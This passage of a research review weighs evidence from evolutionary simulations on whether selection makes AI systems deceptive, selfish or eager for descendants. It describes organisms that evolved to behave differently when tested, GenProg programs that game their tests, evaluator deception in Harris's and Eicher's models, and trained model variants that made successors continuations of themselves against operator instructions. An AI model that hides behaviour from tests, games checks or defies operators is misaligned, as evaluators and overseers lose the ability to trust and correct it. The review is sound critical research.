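The theory doesn't support the further claim that the winners will want descendants. Harris declines to attribute intentions to the programs and treats each successor as a mechanical product of its designer's code. The substitution problem remains, because programs have the same exponent if their lines produce equally fit successors with the same probabilities, whether they want descendants, want coral reefs or fill in a good template without wanting anything. The theory also doesn't require designers to pass on their goals, so a program that wants descendants might design very successful ones that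 want something else.

The theory also leaves out changing circumstances, where Hanson expects a desire for descendants to be most useful. Its programs can't change how they design successors in response to other AIs, people or the state of the population, so they can't benefit from such a desire.

The programs also can't exploit or help one another, because each program's fitness is fixed and doesn't depend on the rest of the population. The theory therefore can't test Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness.

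### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris does address deception directly. Each program in this version has two independent parts, a level of capability and a strategy for deceiving the people who evaluate it. Its fitness is the sum of what the two contribute:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Harris proves that with bounded fitness and locked copies, both parts of fitness, capability and deception, converge to their highest reachable values. For example, if capability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2, a population can reach the maximum of 12 only when both are at their highest, and an honest program can't exceed 10.

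Much of this result follows from the assumptions. Deception in the model uses no resources, never makes a program less capable and always adds the same amount to fitness. If a program instead had a fixed amount of effort to divide between useful work and deception, and each activity added a constant amount to fitness per unit of effort, selection would favour putting all the effort into whichever activity added more. Deception would then disappear if useful work added more.

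Whether selection favors deception also depends on the risk of being caught. Suppose evaluators give no resources to a program that they catch deceiving them. A program with a capability of 10 and a deception bonus of 2 then gains from deceiving only if the chance of being caught is below one in six. If capability rises to 100 and the bonus stays at 2, the chance must be below 2%. More capable AIs would have more to lose from being caught, although they would probably also be harder to catch.

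Breeders can use Harris's theorem to predict what will happen if deception helps programs get copied, but not to find out whether it does. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, though programs could still evolve to get high scores without doing what the measure was meant to reward.

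### Harmful beliefs with good test scores

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection by tests that partly measure the wrong thing. Each simulated AI model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a test score, which is how good it looks in an alignment test, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test score is positive and its true value is negative.

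Every test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average test score of those beliefs. Models with higher fitness are copied more, while true value has no direct effect on copying. At a typical setting, a model whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 1.65 times as many copies on average. An earlier write-up of the project, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, describes runs of 100 generations with 300 models, each holding 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000.

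In the simplest version, test scores and true values follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

If test scores and values are uncorrelated, 25% of beliefs have a positive score and a negative value. At a correlation of 0.8, this share falls to 0.25 − arcsin(0.8)/(2π), or about 10%. Half of all beliefs have positive scores, so about a fifth of those beliefs are harmful even when the test is this accurate.

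When the correlation was zero, deceptive beliefs rose from 25% of the total to about 35% by the end of the runs. Selection removed beliefs with low test scores, so high-scoring beliefs became more common, whether harmful or beneficial. It did not favor harmful beliefs over beneficial ones, and average true value stayed near zero. When the correlation was perfect, there were no deceptive beliefs at the end.

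In the simulation, a harmful belief with a test score of 0.7 helps its model get copied exactly as much as a beneficial belief with the same score, so the gap between a belief's test score and its true value brings no extra copies in itself. This matters for the deception hypothesis because the simulation shows selection failing to remove deceptive beliefs, whereas Harris's theorem describes selection that actively favours deception.

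### Does a small deceptive cluster take over?

Eicher's most striking result comes from a version with three clusters of beliefs:

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

This arrangement is harder for the breeder because the deceptive cluster scores as well as the benign one, so requiring higher scores can't separate them. It does help in the bell-curve version with a correlation of 0.8, where a belief with a test score of 1 has only a 9% chance of being harmful.

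When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. Eicher calls this "a troubling result", but the 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive test score and a negative true value, from any cluster.

Many neutral beliefs meet the second definition from the start. In *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, true values in the neutral cluster have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 42% of neutral beliefs are harmful, and most of those probably have positive test scores. If the final simulation used similar spreads, between 25% and 30% of all beliefs were already deceptive at the start, so the increase to 32% would be small. When half of beliefs come from the deceptive cluster, the same arithmetic gives a starting share of about 55%, almost exactly the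 share Eicher reports at the end.

Models in these runs pass on all their beliefs unchanged, so selection can only change how common each original collection of beliefs is, and each collection mixes good and bad. The final share of deceptive beliefs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, about what would be expected if a single original collection of 50 random beliefs took over each run. A neutral control, with a selection strength of 0, would show how much of the remaining change is due to chance, but the strengths Eicher reports start at 1.

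The evidence of a problem is stronger with mutation, which gives selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, average fitness rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it, while average true value stayed slightly below zero. Models became much better at the test without becoming more beneficial, as one would expect when the test doesn't distinguish the benign cluster from the deceptive one.

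### Better tests

Eicher also tried improving the tests during the runs. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help, and average true value fell by 0.06 compared with the unmodified runs. Gradually raising the correlation between test scores and true values worked better. It lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered fitness, probably because some harmful beliefs that had scored well now scored badly.

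Combining both changes with mutation had the largest effect. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.12. Eicher concludes that fitness also improved, but the results show no significant change in it.

Eicher attributes this success to synergy among the three changes. This is plausible, because a better test is of little use unless mutation supplies new beliefs to select. But it isn't yet established, because Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, as the paper acknowledges, so the changing questions may have contributed nothing. The benefit of a higher correlation is also close to an assumption, because the simulation simply makes the test more accurate. It doesn't address the difficult part, which is how evaluators would do this with real AIs.

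### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Neither model lets an agent behave differently when tested, but digital organisms have evolved to do so by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. To isolate this, he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

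Ofria paused Avida whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. In the main environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

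Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment, so the organisms could no longer recognise a test. Copying speeds still rose, though less. Some organisms performed only some of the time the tasks that made them faster. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could use the task to copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

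This is better evidence for the deception hypothesis than either model, because nobody gave the organisms a deception strategy or decided in advance how much it would be worth. The behaviour was heritable, and it spread because fast organisms that revealed their speed were deleted. It required no intention to deceive. An organism that stops copying itself when it receives certain inputs only acts as if it were hiding something.

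The story also shows a limit of Harris's suggestion about objective measures. Ofria's test was completely automatic, and organisms still evolved to mislead it. Lehman and colleagues report similar problems with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. When the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. When the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, it produced programs that slept forever.

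In another case, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks. Selection couldn't favour that program over the others, because they all benefited equally. A flaw like this mainly harms the breeder, who can no longer tell good programs from bad ones.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often selection produces such behaviour. They do think the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected.

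Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in their self-modifying coding agents, but they warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. Ofria's final method suggests one precaution: measuring each lineage where it operates as well as in tests. He could safely let an organism run at its true speed before deleting it. People who select AIs can safely do the same only for failures that they can detect in time and undo.

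## What happens when the selected agents are language models?

Unlike digital organisms, which can't represent the idea of a descendant, language models can represent almost any goal that people can put into words. Since 2023, researchers have run selection on populations of agents built on these models. In most of these studies, every agent in a population uses the same trained model, and offspring inherit only a prompt, the written instructions that the model reads before it acts.

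An early example, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), gave each agent a "gene" of about a dozen English words describing its personality. A language model worked out how someone with that personality would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also mutated the genes by rephrasing them to sound slightly more cooperative or more selfish.

### Two markets for arithmetic

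The best-controlled experiment so far is by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The researchers then set up two markets:

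- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer incurred a fine of 500 units.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it wrote.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of one used by the five most profitable agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made these copies, instructed to rewrite the prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the copying model had information about how the market paid, and the agents had no feedback or memory, so they couldn't plan for it.

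The neutral control had no payments. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
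| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At the start of both markets, the average agent was losing over 200 units a round. By the end, it was making about 70 a round in the accuracy market but still losing about 60 in the token market, so bankruptcies remained common there.

The evolved prompts are easy to interpret. In the accuracy market they included "Double-check your calculations", and in the token market "Silence is mandatory".

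### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens cost money

Accuracy fell in the token market because it is a correlated trait, meaning that it changes when selection acts on a trait linked to it. The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so it had to work through a long multiplication in its answer, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral control alone, so the link comes from the model and not from selection.

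The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose an agent's relative fitness *w* falls in a straight line as its token use *t* rises, so that *w* = *k* − β*t*. The effect of selection on accuracy *a* is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, a) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, a)$$

This is negative whenever agents that write more are also more accurate. Accuracy falls even though fitness doesn't depend on it.

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral control, without any selection, which complicates the result for the accuracy market. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests (*p* = 0.117), but with only ten runs it could easily be real. The copying model may tend to write prompts that encourage fuller working.

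If so, mutation bias could explain up to half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. It probably explains less, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average and so did less copying than the control. The accuracy market's final accuracy was significantly higher than the control's, but its final token use was not, so selection may not have caused the longer answers. In the token market, the same bias would have pushed accuracy up, and selection must have more than offset that effect.

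The family trees also suggest strong selection in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, although both conditions replaced about two agents a round.

Pilgrim and colleagues say that the token market's agents resemble the selfish AIs Hendrycks describes, since they collect money for useless answers. The resemblance is limited because the researchers set the payments. This makes it a breeder scenario in which the breeder paid for wrong answers, and checking the answers would have removed the problem. The researchers also chose a correlation that was already well known, but a breeder who selects for cheap agents may not know which other traits will change along with cost.

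### Sharing with humans in a farming game

Chassang studies agents with written values and includes humans whose welfare depends on them. In this game, language models manage 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each manager follows a "constitution" of up to ten principles in plain English. This is an explicit goal, because the manager reads it when deciding what to do. Every round has five steps:

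1. Each manager chooses one of two seeds to plant.
2. It meets a random manager who grows the other crop, learns what that manager's constitution says, and decides whether to trade. Making beer takes both crops, so neither gets any unless both agree.
3. It sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. It revises its constitution in light of what happened.
5. Forty farms die and new ones replace them. Managers that invested more are more likely to win a new farm, which inherits the winner's constitution.

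Simple altruists share half their beer and trade with anyone. Selection removes them because a selfish manager with the same amount of beer invests twice as much and wins twice as many farms.

A rule against trading with managers that don't share may prevent this for a time, but the rule tends to disappear. While everyone shares, a manager without the rule does just as well as one with it, so the rule can be lost by chance, and selfish managers can then spread. A second rule, against trading with managers that lack the first, has the same weakness because nobody enforces it. Chassang proves that no finite number of such rules gives lasting protection.

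Strict enforcers reject any partner whose constitution is weaker than their own in any respect, including this one. A rare mutant then has almost nobody to trade with. But selfish managers can still trade with one another, and they find partners more often as they become more common. If a fraction *u* of managers is selfish and strict enforcers give a fraction *s* of their beer to humans, the average investments are

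$$\text{selfish: } u \qquad\qquad \text{strict enforcers: } (1-s)(1-u)$$

If *s* is one half, enforcers take over only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. Below that share they collapse, because they find fewer and fewer partners and still give away half their beer. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten would consist entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

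Conditional enforcers (Chassang calls them "pragmatic") avoid this problem. While they are a minority, they trade with everyone and share nothing, as selfish managers do. They start rejecting partners only once they are a majority, and start sharing only once they are a larger majority. If they eventually share half their beer, that larger majority must be at least two thirds. With these thresholds, they are never at a disadvantage, and under the same assumptions about mutation they make up the whole population at least half the time.

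Chassang tested these predictions with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, running the 100-round game ten times for each constitution. All 100 farms started with the same text. The conditional enforcers in this test differed slightly from those in the theory. They still gave humans 30% of their beer after meeting a partner that didn't share, and they judged the state of the population by how much beer humans had received in the previous round.

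| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer with one level | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Conditional enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The theory correctly predicts this ranking, and ten runs per constitution with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same order. Strict enforcement helped humans less than its share suggests, because the many rejected trades reduced the total amount of beer. Conditional enforcers did worse than the theory predicted, and their sharing also declined over time. Under the other three constitutions, sharing had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds.

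Chassang suggests that mutation is lopsided, since a manager can weaken a principle in many ways but is unlikely to rediscover it once it is gone. This imbalance could matter more than the paper implies. Each round, there is a 25% chance that one of a constitution's ten slots is rewritten from scratch, so any given principle has a 2.5% chance of being lost. After 100 rounds, only about 8% of constitutions would still have their original sharing principle, even without selection. If managers gave away half their beer until they lost the principle and nothing afterwards, they would give about 18% over the whole game. The altruists gave 13.9%, so rewriting alone could account for most of their decline.

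Rewriting was equally common under all four constitutions, but it may still have affected the ranking. The altruists' constitution has one principle that mentions giving beer to humans, the next two constitutions have two each, and the conditional enforcers' has three. A constitution that mentions humans more often is less likely to lose every mention through rewriting. A neutral control that gave new farms to random managers would show how much of the ranking is due to selection.

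The game is relevant to Hendrycks's forecast because agents can help humans by giving up some of their own expansion. But humans in the game have no control and give nothing in return, so simple altruism almost inevitably fails. The finding that agents can slow this failure by choosing whom to trade with is more informative.

### Cooperation between language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied how language-model agents treat one another in a "donor game". A donor gives up some of its resources, and its partner receives twice as much. Partners never meet again, but a donor can see how its partner recently treated others. Each generation had 12 agents and played 12 rounds. The six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

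Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Claude's results seemed to depend on how much the first generation gave away. First-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average in the three runs where cooperation rose, but only 44% and 47% in the other two.

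This was an important early demonstration, but it doesn't establish that selection caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out mutation bias. They also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could have adjusted their strategies deliberately.

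Later studies have used newer models and many more runs. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents inherited one of these attitudes, and copies of successful agents replaced randomly chosen ones until only one attitude remained. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models, using 12 agents and 500 runs per condition. When the attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and the neutral attitude won most often in the other two.

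When eight of the 12 agents start out aggressive, aggression would win 67% of runs without selection, because every agent would have the same chance of being the ancestor of the final population. With selection and 10% of moves reversed at random, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs, depending on the combination, and it exceeded 67% in only three of the 12 combinations.

Better aggressive strategies could change this. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the aggressive ones went from earning 61% as much as the cooperative ones to 91%.

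Cooperation does much worse in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who tended to copy one another's choice of model and attitude (selfish or collective) when it earned more. In one game, the simulator doubles every contribution and divides the total equally among the players. A player who contributes one unit therefore takes a net loss of 0.50 units in a group of four, but 0.97 in a group of 64.

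After 2,000 generations, 40% of users had the collective attitude when they played in groups of four, compared with 11% in groups of 64. Mutation alone would have kept the figure near 50%. The collective attitude was more common in a game about a shared resource, where 56% of users had it in small groups and 19% in large groups. Players could see only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a defector as they can in the prisoner's dilemma.

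There is less evidence about deception. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used the replicator equation to compare agents with different objectives. The agents wrote programs that could read each other's code. Cooperative agents did best in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agents that simply maximised their payoff did best in a game that required spatial reasoning. Deceptive agents did not do best in either game.

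*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that deception wins when agents evolve, but "evolve" here means that an agent bids for a contract, reflects on the record of the bidding and rewrites its own instructions once. One model that had permission to deceive raised its win rate from 12% to 56% this way, and it also lied more. This is evidence that an agent can learn to deceive by reflecting on its failures, but not evidence about selection, because no variant leaves more copies than another. Even before any rewriting, and without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids.

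### What do the agents inherit?

When prompts evolve, the model's weights stay the same, so selection acts on the instructions given to a model that already has values. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) attributes all of its agents' behaviour, including their strategies for reproducing, to what the model learned in training, which it calls "genetic memory". Willis and colleagues go a little further by letting users switch between three existing models, but selection still can't produce a new model.

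This makes both positive and negative results harder to interpret. If a model refuses to follow harmful prompts, harmful behaviour may fail to spread however useful it would be. If an agent shows a trait that someone predicted, the trait may come from training rather than from selection.

*TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents on a grid, where they gather food and have limited lifespans. Their offspring inherit personality traits with mutations, and parents decide how much energy to give them. One agent said, "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." This fits Hanson's prediction, but the model could also have learned to talk this way from human text. Such statements would support Hanson only if selection made the aims they express more common than in a neutral control, and if those aims also affected what agents did.

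### Patience and care for offspring

No published study seems to have used selection to make language-model agents more or less patient. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) comes fairly close, because its agents could choose when to reproduce. Most reproduced near the minimum energy required, while others saved up more energy first. But all the agents started with identical prompts, so these differences are not evidence of inherited variation in patience.

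Researchers already have a way to measure a language model's time preference. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between $100 now and another sum one month to five years later, and works out the interest rate that their answers imply. Researchers could give agents this test before and after many generations of selection.

The farming game would be a good place to try this if managers could store beer for later rounds and lost it when their farm died. Forty per cent of farms die each round and the total number stays constant, so the growth-plus-mortality rule predicts that waiting a round is worthwhile only if the stored beer grows by more than two thirds. A neutral control would again be essential, because the copying model might tend to write prudent advice even without selection.

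The closest study of concern for offspring is *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Its agents hunt, gather, share food and fight in a simulated prehistoric society. Newborns are weak and usually need food from their parents. The researchers wrote four moral types into the prompts. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who help others, and kin-focused agents help their family. Selfish agents have offspring but don't care for them. Offspring inherit their parent's type without mutation.

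Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. The table shows how many runs each type survived:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Caring for offspring helped most when food was plentiful and a family could support itself. When agents had less time to communicate, kin-focused agents often failed to arrange hunts with others, and their families died out. But with so few runs and only two founders of each type, chance could explain much of the difference between settings.

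The study also can't show whether selection would produce agents that value descendants, because Zhou and colleagues gave every agent, including the selfish ones, the basic aim of surviving and reproducing. The types differed in whom they helped, so the experiment compares ways of pursuing that aim.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) measures models' preferences about their successors, though without selection. Unmodified models left a successor under the operator's control in 96% of cases. Variants trained to identify with their exact weights or with a single running copy mostly still left the successor under the operator's control, since it couldn't be "them". Variants trained to identify with something a successor could share made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instructions.

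Training can therefore produce models that differ in how much they care about successors, and successors could inherit these differences through their weights. Researchers could test Hanson's prediction more directly by letting these variants compete, copying them with small changes to their weights, and seeing whether concern for successors spreads.

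## How far do the results depend on the modeller's choices?

Anyone who simulates evolution has to make choices that no theory settles, such as how to encode a strategy and which of two agents reproduces when their scores are equal. When researchers rebuilt some well-known simulations and changed choices like these, they sometimes got the opposite result.

### Different encodings of the same strategies

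In *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006) evolved players for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied only the representation, which is how a player's strategy is encoded. Cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90%.

*Representation in Evolutionary Computation*, by Ashlock, McGuinness and Ashlock, describes a comparison of ten ways of representing players. Each population had 36 players, and every pair played 150 rounds. Players could see their opponent's last three moves. The researchers kept mutation and the mixing of parents' genomes as similar as the representations allowed. After 250 generations, they counted a population as cooperative if its players averaged at least 2.8 points a round, where full cooperation gives 3. The chance of a population ending up cooperative ranged from zero to about 95%,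 depending on the representation.

The most informative comparison is between lookup tables and small neural networks. A lookup table lists a response to each of the eight possible sequences of three moves, so there are 256 (2⁸) possible tables. The networks can express the same 256 strategies. Yet lookup tables were among the most cooperative representations, while the networks never produced a cooperative population, even when the researchers built in a bias towards cooperating.

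One reason is that random populations start out different. Wendy Ashlock (2007), in *Why Some Representations Are More Cooperative Than Others For Prisoner's Dilemma*, found significant differences between the starting strategies of tables, networks and a third representation. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A random lookup table has a 1 in 256 chance of always defecting. Now take a network with a single neuron, which multiplies three inputs (each +1 or −1) by three weights, adds a bias *b*, and defects if the total is positive. It always defects if *b* is larger than the sizes of the three weights added together. If the weights and the bias are equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the chance of this is

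$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \frac{b^3}{6}\,db = \frac{1}{48}$$

That is more than five times the chance for a table. Tit for tat also has a 1 in 48 chance, so the calculation explains why the networks in the study had a different starting point, but not why they failed to cooperate.

Mutation also works differently, because changing one entry in a table changes the response to one sequence of moves, whereas changing one weight in a network can change several responses. *Evolution of Strategies with Different Representation Schemes* (Ishibuchi, Ohyanagi and Nojima, 2011) comes close to isolating this effect. Some players inherited strings of ones and zeros, and others inherited strings of numbers between 0 and 1, which the simulator rounded to 0 or 1 before play. Players with the number strings earned less on average. Random strings of both kinds give the same mix of strategies at the start, so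 the difference must come from how the strings mutate and combine.

The choice of encoding affects the evidence on selfishness. Proofs about which strategies can invade others don't depend on it, so extortioners still do badly against each other. But how often an evolving population reaches cooperation may depend heavily on the encoding.

### Axelrod's norms

A few years after his tournaments, Axelrod published a model of how groups enforce norms. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness. Boldness is the highest risk of being seen that the agent will accept when it defects, and vengefulness is its chance of punishing a defector it sees. Defecting earns an agent 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

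Because punishing lowers an agent's own score, agents evolve to stop doing it, and defection takes over. Axelrod therefore added "metanorms", under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and ignores it. In five runs of 100 generations each, a norm against defecting became established every time.

Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's model of norms 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

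The payoffs explain why. Suppose everyone always punishes, and each of the other 19 agents has a chance *S* of seeing a defection. A defector gains 3 while the others lose 1, which puts it 4 points ahead. It then loses 19 × 9 × *S*, or 171*S*, in punishments on average, while each of the others spends 2*S* on punishing it. Defecting therefore gives an advantage only if

$$4 > (171 - 2)S, \qquad \text{or} \quad S < \frac{4}{169} \approx 2.4\%$$

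So agents evolve to defect only when hardly anyone will see. But then hardly anyone sees a failure to punish either, so agents that no longer punish do as well as the rest. Vengefulness drifts by chance, and once it is low enough, bold agents take over. The rules in Chassang's farming game can disappear in the same way, even while everyone obeys them.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed the settings:

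| Change to the metanorms model | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut to a tenth | The norm collapses much sooner |
| Cost and severity of metanorm punishment cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |
| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |

The formula explains the last result, which seems backwards. A reward of 10 raises the threshold from 4/169 (2.4%) to 11/169 (6.5%), so agents defect often enough for others to notice who fails to punish. The second change arguably makes the model more realistic, because in the original an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.

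Galan and Izquierdo don't blame Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for much longer runs in 1986. Hanson's predictions are about what happens after enough selection, so the result after 100 generations would have been misleading as a test of them. For other purposes, one could argue that 100 generations matter more than a million, since real societies rarely stay the same for long.

### The dispute over tags

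*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) reports 30 simulation runs of 30,000 generations each. Each of 100 agents had a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent donated to a randomly chosen partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Each donation took 0.1 from the donor and gave the recipient 1. The agents had no memory, so they couldn't return favours, yet they donated 73.6% of the time when each had three chances to donate per generation. Riolo and colleagues concluded that agents can evolve to cooperate just by helping those similar to themselves.

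Tolerance couldn't fall below zero, so agents with identical tags had to help each other. Most meetings were between such agents, because a single cluster usually dominated the population and nearly all its members soon had exactly the same tag. When Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, agents could refuse everyone, and the donation rate fell to 1.48%.

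In their reply, Riolo and colleagues blame a strong mutation bias towards never donating. This is a fair point, because one offspring in ten had its tolerance changed, up or down with equal probability, so an agent with zero tolerance had a 5% chance of producing an offspring that never donated. Riolo and colleagues say that cooperation can return when mutation is less biased, because new clusters of donors form as cheats ruin the old ones. This is plausible, but they give no donation rates for runs with less bias. They also concede that the extent of cooperation depends on many factors, which is a weaker claim than their original.

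Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, wrote two independent versions of the original model. The two agreed with each other but not with the published results. With two chances to donate per generation, agents in the new versions donated 43% of the time, compared with 4% in the published results. The results differed because the published description didn't specify which of two agents reproduces when their scores are tied. Edmonds and Hales had settled ties at random, and could match the published figures only by always favouring the first agent of the pair.

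They then tried other changes, with three chances to donate. When they fixed tolerance at zero and settled ties at random, agents still donated 75% of the time, so the cooperation came from helping agents with identical tags, not merely similar ones. When they added slight errors in copying tags, donations fell from 74% to 4%. Donations fell to zero when agents could donate only if their tags differed by less than the tolerance, instead of by no more than it.

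This leaves the much narrower result that cooperation can evolve among exact copies that cannot refuse each other. Software makes exact copies more easily than animals do, but those copies need not help each other.

### Why results are fragile

In both models, the way agents varied and reproduced affected the results as much as the payoffs did. Researchers tend to choose mutation rules for convenience, and a rule that looks neutral can produce one kind of agent far more often than another.

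Small populations add a lot of chance. In a standard model where one agent at a time reproduces and another dies, a single mutant with *r* times the fitness of the other *N* − 1 agents takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - 1/r^N}$$

In a population of *N* agents, a mutant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/*N*. With 20 agents, a 1% advantage raises this chance only from 5% to 5.5%, and an experimenter would need more than 10,000 runs to detect the difference reliably. With 1,000 agents, the same advantage raises the chance tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Several of the experiments with language models used only 12 or 20 agents, so they could easily miss weak selection.

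Pilot runs can also mislead if a researcher tries settings until something interesting evolves and reports only the last one, because readers can't tell how narrow the conditions for that result are. In the tag model, raising the number of chances to donate from two to three increased the donation rate from 4% to 74%. Riolo and colleagues published both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on that setting.

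Sometimes the modeller builds the outcome into the fitness score. Finocchiaro and Mathias, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explicitly optimise for mutual cooperation. This is a sensible way to find cooperative strategies, but it can't show that selection would favour them without the extra reward. Harris's model has a similar limitation, because it assumes that deception adds to fitness.

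### When nothing evolves

Suppose someone thinks a prediction is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, a simulation will produce the predicted trait with probability *q*, and if it is false, the trait will never appear. After a run without the trait, the probability that the prediction is true should be

$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

This probability is about 9% if *q* is 90%, so the prediction is probably wrong, but it is 44% if *q* is 20%. If the representation can't encode the trait, *q* is zero and the probability stays at 50%, no matter how many runs the experimenter does.

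In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?*, a physicist describes simulations of cooperation. When each agent had to either cheat everyone or cooperate with everyone, all the agents became cheaters and the population died off. Letting agents be nicer to some partners than to others was enough for cooperation to become widespread. The first result was therefore weak evidence about agents that can tell their partners apart.

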